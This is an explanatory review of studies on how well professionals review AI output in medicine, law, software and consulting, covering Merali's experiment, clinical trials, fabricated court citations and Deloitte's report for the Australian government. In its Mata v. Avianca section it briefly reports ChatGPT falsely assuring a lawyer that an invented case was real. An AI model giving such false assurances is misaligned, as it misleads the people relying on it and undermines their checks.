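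The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Thomas Malone, a co-author of the review, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this is because someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The hotel-review and bird-identification experiments fit this explanation. The AI was equally accurate in both, but people improved on it only with the birds, where they were the better of the two. So the same AI error rate was below the break-even point for one task and well above it for the other.

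Part of the average loss may be a statistical effect. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any one experiment, and comparing their joint work with the higher score makes it look slightly worse than it is. This is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54. A bigger problem is that results varied so much between experiments that the average is little help in predicting the result in a particular office.

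Most of the systems were also not generative. Many classified images or predicted a number, and people could accept or reject the answer but not rework it. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that generative AI was better suited to collaboration because people can draft, edit and rework material with it.

The pooled evidence does not yet support this. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with their earlier review. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight outliers from the 54 experiments behind the second figure reduced the loss to 0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes time, so many of them probably tested models that are now old.

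Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI agent rechecked 30 papers and found no wrong figures, which is reassuring, though the sample was small.

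### Whether people had a chance to learn

The typical participant in the 2024 review's experiments judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these conditions make people look worse at using AI than they are. A radiologist who has used the same software for a year has had time to notice that it struggles with, say, older scanners, unlike someone who first used it half an hour ago.

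Berger and colleagues re-examined the review's 74 papers and found only ten in which participants received feedback on the right answers. Synergy was somewhat higher in those studies. The contrast was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. With feedback, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30, and without it they fell short by 0.31. Berger and colleagues reason that an explanation helps only if people can find out whether explanations like it tend to be right.

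This objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and the uncertainty range for their average includes zero. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so the ones that provided it may have used easier tasks or better systems. Shaw and Nave's randomised experiment is better evidence that feedback can help. Payment and feedback together doubled the rejection of wrong answers, though their effects can't be separated.

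Learning also doesn't always produce better review. In three studies detailed enough to follow people over time, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals to learn from. This brings their results closer to the AI's, but a reviewer who always agrees with the AI doesn't improve its output.

### Merali's experiment with 13 models

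Averages across different experiments can't show what happens when people doing the same task get a better model. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most recruited through the online platform Prolific. Almost half had at least five years' experience in their field. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models, which they used through a text chat.

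The quality comparison covers five tasks that needed only analysis and writing. In one, a manager had to choose among three steel suppliers for a transit project and justify the choice in a memo. In another, an analyst had to decide whether a shop's new checkout page had raised the share of visitors who bought something. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the work from 0 to 7. Merali also collected 109 answers that 11 of the models wrote by themselves and had graders score them on the same rubric.

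People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged 4.34. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But people with AI scored about 4.35 regardless of how much computing power was used to train their model.

| Model | AI alone | Person with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
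| Strongest | 5.0 to 6.0 | About 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

Both rows show augmentation, because 4.3 is higher than the 3.52 that people scored alone. Only the people with weaker models achieved synergy. An employer who compared staff with and without AI would see an improvement of about 0.8 points in either case, and would not learn that the strongest models could have scored higher by themselves.

In Merali's study, scores for people working with AI stayed roughly flat as the models' training compute increased, but this estimate is imprecise. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of about 0.27 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Scores for AI alone rose with compute, and the difference between the two trends is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

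The size of the loss is less certain. The study had 109 answers from 11 models, so each model's average rests on about ten. On Merali's fitted trend, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would score about 5 by itself, and a model would need about 10²⁸ to reach 6. The trend suggests a loss of around two-thirds of a point at 10²⁶ operations, much less than the scores of the best individual models imply.

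Merali reports that newer models helped people work faster instead, with tasks taking 8% less time for each year of model progress. But this estimate treats people who had no AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the effect of having AI at all. Among AI users alone, more training compute did not reliably shorten the work.

### Whether people made good answers worse

The experiment does not establish Merali's conclusion that participants with the strongest models "actively degrade" the output, because they were not given the AI's finished answers to edit. They had to request what they wanted through a chat window. Someone who pasted in half the brief, or asked only for an outline, may never have seen an answer that would have scored 6.

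Others may have barely used the model. Participants rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5 on average. Suppose that a third of the people with a model whose answer scored 6 submitted that answer untouched, and the rest ignored it and scored 3.52. Their average would be 4.35, even though nobody had made an answer worse. A low average with a strong model is therefore not in itself evidence of bad editing. But this pattern can't fully explain the results, since people with the weaker models also reached about 4.3, which they could not have done by copying or ignoring answers that scored 3.5.

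The payment scheme may have discouraged participants from aiming higher. They earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so raising a 5 to a 6 earned nothing extra. But the average grade was below 5, so many participants missed a bonus they presumably wanted. Fixed pay per task may have mattered more, because every extra minute spent improving an answer lowered their hourly earnings.

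The tasks also gave people little to contribute. They took about 26 minutes on average, and the brief contained nearly everything a participant needed to know. A real procurement manager might remember that a steel supplier had sent the wrong grade last year. Merali invented the suppliers in the study, so participants had no past dealings with them to draw on.

Finally, the graders may have given AI answers too much credit for being thorough and well written. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often than those without it, but graders found the GPT-4 group's recommendations more coherent. Merali's graders were experienced and graded the weaker models no higher than people, so polish alone did not earn a higher grade. It may still explain some of the strongest models' lead.

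Merali has shown that people with access to strong models often hand in work that is worse than those models could produce. The remedy depends on the cause. If people ask the AI for the wrong things, an employer could have it produce a complete draft from the original brief. But if people are making good drafts worse, a complete draft would give them more good material to damage.

### What people do with good output

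Nobody appears to have repeated Merali's experiment with finished drafts, but three newer studies recorded both what the AI gave people and what they did with it.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest parallel, a randomised trial in the paper's 2026 version. In the trial, 101 general physicians in the United States wrote plans for patients whose doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Each physician handled six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat window for GPT-5.4 (a 2026 model), and two with any tool they liked. Wu and colleagues scored the plans against lists of possible actions, most of them suggested by AI models. Panels made up mainly of specialists had rated these actions for appropriateness and potential harm. Errors that could cause serious harm counted for more.

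Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources but scored below leading models working alone. The chats help explain this shortfall. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they often left appropriate actions it suggested out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4's contribution to the chats.

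The physicians therefore knew useful things that GPT-5.4 had not suggested in those chats, so together they could have done better than either alone. They missed that gain mainly because the physicians left things out of their plans. Some omissions may have been reasonable, because the scoring rewarded complete plans and a busy doctor may not write down routine follow-up advice. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility, although they had told both the physicians and the models to be comprehensive.

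Earlier trials with doctors had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians. Those who used a language model scored 76%, and those who didn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 and also reviews two later trials, from 2025 and 2026. AI improved doctors' scores in both, but neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies to pool and reached a similar conclusion, with a great deal of uncertainty.

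In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians did not have to prompt the AI. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a finished answer, with sources, from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model. They could keep or change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

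Consulting the AI helped the physicians, but their final answers were still about five percentage points less accurate than the AI's own. The study's counts imply that the AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

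If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the AI's answers, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors, a catch rate of 34%, and replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones, a wrong-correction rate of about 10%. At those rates, review improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. This AI was wrong 12.5% of the time, so accepting all of its answers would have been more accurate than reviewing them.

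In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's right one. In the other six, the physician and the AI both had the right answer at first, but the physician changed to a wrong one. Answering first probably made physicians more attached to their answers. In ordinary review, where the AI's answer comes first, they might have accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong.

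Editing can also make a text worse. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) recorded and analysed every keystroke as people with relevant experience revised abstracts of computer science papers. Each participant received finished abstracts, either all written by the papers' authors or all generated by AI, and earned a reward if reviewers accepted the edited version. Because the abstracts were already finished, the participants' prompting skill did not affect the results.

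Across 869 sessions of editing abstracts, changes tended to improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest. Sessions averaged about 300 individual edits, but the abstracts were not better overall. Editing made the AI abstracts more concise, but also made it harder to tell who was doing what in their sentences.

This resembles Merali's pattern on a small scale, with people moving both good and bad text towards the middle. Some of that would happen by chance, since a passage with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise. The scores also measured only linguistic features, such as how directly sentences link subjects to verbs, and not whether the abstract was accurate or interesting, so an editor who made a sentence clumsier to correct an exaggerated claim would have lost points.

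### Cases where people improved on the AI

Some combinations of human and AI judgment are more accurate than AI alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking AI output, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone. A person who rates every claim independently can be useful in such a system even if giving them the final say on every claim would make the results worse.

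The gain can be tiny, however. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a wider range of questions and reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. Shi and colleagues used questions that left much more room for people to help, but their methods of choosing between human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two.

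Expert editing may help most in ways these studies do not score. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate. The doctors corrected occasional mistakes, but much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations.

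An AI draft might tell a patient to return for a check-up after surgery without mentioning that this hospital holds its clinic on Thursdays. The patient needs to know the day, but a test of accuracy would not count adding it as an improvement, because the draft was already correct. Sharma and colleagues did not show that patients were better off with the edited answers. When doctors told the AI what to change rather than editing the text themselves, they saved effort, but new errors appeared.

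This kind of local knowledge helps a reviewer even when the model is much better at medicine or business in general. The reviewer still has to edit selectively. A doctor who adds the clinic's opening hours improves the answer, but may undo the benefit by also rewriting a correct paragraph about eye drops from memory.

### How better models change the value of review

In Merali's experiment, people improved the output of the weakest models the most, and the 2024 review found gains where people were stronger than the AI. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to remove. The formula applies directly to the dermatology questions, but only by analogy to Merali's grades, which are not a count of right and wrong answers.

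If those physicians caught errors and spoiled right answers at the same rates, they would lower an AI's error rate from 40% to about 33%. But if the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, they would have to spoil no more than about 1.8% of its right answers to improve it with the same catch rate. They actually spoiled almost six times that share, though they might well defer more to an AI they knew to be so accurate.

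In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model this kind of adjustment mathematically. A worker has limited time and decides how much to spend on each project. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less time on each project and completes more of them, so total output rises.

A worker who overrates the AI reduces their own effort too much. Over some range, a better AI then lowers the total amount of successful work, because the lost effort outweighs the improvement in the AI. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits when it improves, but more slowly, because they keep spending time on projects that no longer need their effort.

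Qi and Wang do not test this theory on real workers, but it suggests that Merali's flat grades may understate the value of better models, because participants could not use the time they saved for more tasks. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study seem closer to underrating the AI, while Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed most of its wrong answers, seem closer to overrating it. Telling all staff to be more sceptical would help only those who overrate the AI.

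A reviewer's knowledge matters more when it differs from the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. One such error is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. If a manager and an AI both read the same misleading sales report, their agreement should not make the manager much more confident.

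If the AI already has all the reviewer's information and uses it well, the reviewer can only leave the output alone or make it worse. But a reviewer who has spoken to the client, visited the building or examined the patient may have information the AI lacks, and so be able to improve the output however strong the model becomes.

Firms may also keep reviewers because removing an AI's last errors is expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than it is worth, so keeping people involved is cheaper. Reviewers help only if they remove more errors than they add, which gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate.

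Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many organisations overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, and recommended randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. For a firm that already reviews AI drafts, the cheapest test would be to save the original version of some drafts and have experts grade the original and reviewed versions without knowing which is which. Only a comparison with the AI's own output can show whether review makes it worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians using AI scored almost 12 points higher than unaided physicians but five points lower than the AI alone.

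## What review prevents and lets through in medicine, law, software and consulting

Professionals who review AI output in their own field catch some harmful errors but miss many others, including some that a minute's checking would have exposed. The evidence is best in medicine because researchers have counted both the errors caught and the errors missed. In law and consulting, most of what is known comes from failures that became public.

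### Doctors' messages and records

A doctor can check an AI's draft against the patient's record, published guidance and their own training. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages. It also describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors.

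One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

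The doctors missed simple errors about as often as errors that required a diagnosis. By contrast, the online workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues flagged 82% of simple errors, probably because finding wrong figures was their only task. A doctor answering a patient is also thinking about tone, next steps and the other messages waiting. The simulation with doctors was small and involved no real patients.

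Correcting drafts also takes time. Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors and concluded that AI errors can take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

Review worked better in a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors in the eye department prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Nine wrote them from scratch in a template, and eight corrected drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025. Specialists then rated the documents and the unedited AI drafts without knowing how each was written.

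The corrected drafts scored higher than the doctors' own documents on most measures of quality, and the unedited drafts scored lowest. Few of the studies in the previous section found such synergy. The model was weak, so the doctors had more to improve. Everything in a discharge summary should also be in the patient's record, so a doctor can check the draft against the record line by line.

Correcting a drafted summary took about a minute less than writing one from scratch, which took roughly seven minutes. Correcting a drafted referral letter took almost a minute longer than writing one from scratch, which took only about three. Neither difference was statistically significant, but reading a draft plausibly saves no time when the document is short. The quality ratings warrant some caution because only one specialist rated each case, the specialists were co-authors of the study, and the department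 had helped to develop the software.

### Faulty advice on diagnosis

A diagnosis is harder to check than a summary because the patient's record doesn't contain the answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

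| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. Consulting the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did.

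The result shows that doctors could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given the faulty advice did better or worse than they would have done alone.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported better results with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they revised their own answers after seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI went first.

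The AI alone averaged 87%. Its small lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The trial therefore shows augmentation but does not establish synergy. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's output, seeing it improved their decisions on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and worsened them in 8%.

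As with the missed lung nodules in Langlotz's example, a second opinion from an AI helps only if the AI and the doctor fail on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point. Everett and colleagues found that the two opinions can become less independent when the AI sees the doctor's answer first. In a sample of their cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. The doctor may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answer.

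Citations can also create false confidence. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Doctors who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The figures for wrong advice are based on few decisions, but they suggest that a citation persuades doctors whether or not the answer is right. Adding sources to AI output therefore doesn't necessarily help the person checking it.

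### What happened in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from everyday practice comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024 the clinics added a button to their records system that sent the officer's notes to GPT-4o for comment. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained doctors examined 1,469 of the resulting records from July to September 2024.

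The doctors judged that the AI had given potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%). In 67 of those, the officer's final notes included some or all of the advice. In the other 48 (42%), the officer did not act on it.

That 42% is close to a catch rate from real work, but it probably overstates how many errors the officers noticed. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all the records, so they may have ignored some of the harmful advice along with the rest. Some of the 67 were also not new errors. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases that evaluators had rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the officer had already written down. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

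The AI's comments also led officers to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of the 547 initial notes that had raised safety concerns among the evaluators. In 362 records, however, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones, and describe harmful advice as much more likely to be followed. But the comparison is uneven, because officers can follow an endorsement of the existing plan by doing nothing, while following a warning means changing the plan. The figures may reflect reluctance to change plans more than a tendency to follow bad advice.

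The same team then tested whether the system improved patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version, still based on GPT-4o. This version commented automatically and marked its concerns green, yellow or red. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025.

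The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

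Officers with AI kept better notes, and expert reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But their patients were not clearly healthier, which is a reason to be careful with studies that score only what clinicians write. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and recovery also depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

Expert doctors in the trial also reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts, the AI's most serious warnings, and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these could have involved the less sound advice, so at least 634 involved good advice. As with the American physicians whom Wu and colleagues studied, the larger loss came from leaving good suggestions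 unused.

The trial compares officers with and without AI. It does not measure how much harm the officers prevented by reviewing the AI's advice, because no group of patients received treatment from the AI alone.

### Errors that a final check misses

In medicine, the most dangerous AI errors are often omissions. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on requests for specialist advice, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors that could have caused severe harm. A doctor who verifies every sentence of a treatment plan may not notice that an urgent blood test is missing.

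A reviewer who sees only an AI system's final diagnosis will also miss any unsafe decisions the system made before reaching it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases in stages, giving AI systems only the information that clinicians could have had at each point. The systems ranged from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Among the runs on hospital cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, such as planning to send a high-risk patient home too early.

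Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects. For 150 first errors, they either told the system to reject its decision and reconsider, or explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. A bare rejection fixed 25% of the errors, and an explanation fixed 74%. But a new potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30% of the explained corrections, compared with 20% of the bare rejections. A doctor who corrects an AI system's first mistake therefore has to keep watching it. The doctor also needs to know the right answer to explain the correction.

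### Invented cases in court filings

The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for checking it, and the opposing lawyers and the judge may check it again. They can look up a cited case in a legal database in about a minute, and if it isn't there, the problem is usually obvious.

One of the first known failures came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in a New York federal court. His lawyers filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find them and told the court. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

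The ruling also explains how the lawyers missed something so easy to check. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. When he could not find one of them, he did not conclude that it was fake. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions, because he trusted Schwartz. The filing nominally had two reviewers, but neither read the cases. The lawyers then made matters worse by standing by the decisions after the court had questioned them.

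The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that publicity about the case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he calls this naive. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 1,352 in April 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

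The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day after that. More people were using AI and courts had learned to look for invented citations, so the growth doesn't establish that lawyers became more careless. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't rule out growth in AI use as a cause. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so not every entry is a failure of professional review.

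The tedium of checking citations is a likelier reason for most of the recent cases than ignorance of the risk, because the early cases were widely reported. Checking one citation is quick, but at two minutes each, a brief with 40 takes 80 minutes, and the lawyer may find that they are all real. An invented citation also has a plausible name, court and date, so a hurried lawyer can't tell which one to look up.

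### Software and automated tests

Software developers usually review AI-written code by reading it and running it. They also have automated tests, a kind of check that the other professions mostly lack. Each test is a small program that runs the code with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test for an online shop might confirm that a £100 order with a 20% discount costs £80. Once somebody has written the test, a computer can repeat it in seconds after every change, even when the reviewer is tired.

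Tests find only the errors somebody thought to test for. The shop's code could pass the £80 test and still accept a discount of 120%, which would leave the shop owing the customer money. If the same AI writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI-written code that passes tests is ready to use. It gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR staff reviewed the code that had passed, they found none of it ready to add to the projects as it stood. Common problems included missing tests and documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical piece.

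The tests had saved reviewers from reading a lot of code that didn't work, but people still had to find the other problems. Many of these were quality problems that would annoy the next developer without affecting the program's users, so they are less serious than a missed blood clot. The sample was small, and the coding models of late 2026 are far stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Review can also cancel out the time AI saves. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on about half. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time reading code they then threw away.

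These developers evidently did not approve everything they saw. The trial measured time rather than defects, so it doesn't show what share of defects they caught. The slowdown may also not apply to newer tools. Still, the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason for employers not to rely on staff surveys when estimating how much time review takes.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

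In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's consultants were supposed to check their own report, and the department could check it again before publishing it in July 2025. Neither noticed that the report cited sources that did not exist.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. Fortune (2025) reports that the errors also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

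Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on 22 August 2025 it forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. The report had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. The journalist also said that the report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a point about system design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

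The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had not told it about two other uses, summarising a legal case and completing and formatting citations, and later acknowledged that these had probably contributed to the errors. The department's letter describes both as publishing tasks. If staff considered these tasks clerical, they may have done them after the experts had finished reading, when nobody expected new mistakes.

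Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the whole report. Staff corrected the footnotes and reference list and rewrote the summary of the court case. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. The department also said that the substance stood, though it had earlier warned Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the analysis's substance and credibility. An outside reader cannot easily tell whether the errors affected the findings, because correcting a footnote doesn't show whether the argument depended on the source.

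The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports a confirmed refund of more than A$97,000. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, so the government got back around 22%. Rastogi (2025), in *How Much Could Replacing Human Expertise With AI Cost You?*, gives the refund as $290,000, but that is roughly the price of the whole report in US dollars.

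Rastogi argues that either nobody read the report before Deloitte delivered it or the readers lacked the expertise to recognise fabricated citations. He concludes that firms need more senior reviewers. Rudge's role partly supports him, since a specialist who knows the people in a field can spot a book they never wrote. But the readers may have been competent and not looked up the footnotes. A junior employee with a library catalogue could have found that Crawford's books were missing. Finding the misuse of Carney's article, however, required reading the article and understanding the argument.

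### What incident records leave out

The 2,184 court cases and the embarrassed consulting firm can't show that professional review is ineffective, because incident records count only failures. A catch rate also requires the number of errors that reviewers caught, and nobody reports a fake citation that a lawyer deleted before filing. Suppose that 100 filings with invented cases reach the courts in a month. The public record would look the same whether lawyers had removed invented cases from another 900 filings, catching 90% of the faulty ones, or from only 25, catching 20%.

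The records also lack the total number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI. Without that total, a rising count could mean that review is getting worse, or that review is improving while AI use grows faster.

Even the record of failures is incomplete. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. An error is recorded only if somebody finds it, proves it and thinks it worth mentioning. An invented case easily meets those conditions, but a real case that an AI has subtly misdescribed may go unnoticed or be mistaken for ordinary bad lawyering. The records therefore probably exaggerate the share of AI errors that are easy to verify.

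The Kenyan study shows how much an incident log can miss. The follow-up reviews linked no harm to the AI's advice, so a log of injured patients would have been empty. But doctors who read a sample of 1,469 of all the records found 115 pieces of potentially harmful advice, and 67 records in which such advice had reached the notes. They could therefore also calculate how often this happened. A law firm could do something similar by saving AI drafts and comparing a random sample with the final filings.

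Incident records can still show that a type of error can get past everyone, and how it did so. *Mata v. Avianca* is good evidence that two lawyers can each leave the checking to someone else, though it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### How cheaply an error can be verified

All four professions have some errors that are cheap to verify and others that are expensive.

| Profession | Cheap to verify | Expensive to verify |
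|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether code gives the expected result in a test | Untested situations, security and how easy the code will be to maintain |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether the case supports the argument and whether a better one contradicts it |
| Consulting | Whether a source exists and a calculation is right | Whether the advice is sound |
| Medicine | Whether a summary matches the record and a drug name or dose is right | Whether the diagnosis is correct and nothing important is missing |

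Software checks take the least effort because a computer can run them on every change without anyone deciding to. Looking up a legal case takes only a little more, but a person usually has to choose to do it, and Schwartz and LoDuca did not. The same was true of Deloitte's footnotes. Checks this easy are worth requiring, but busy professionals may still skip them.

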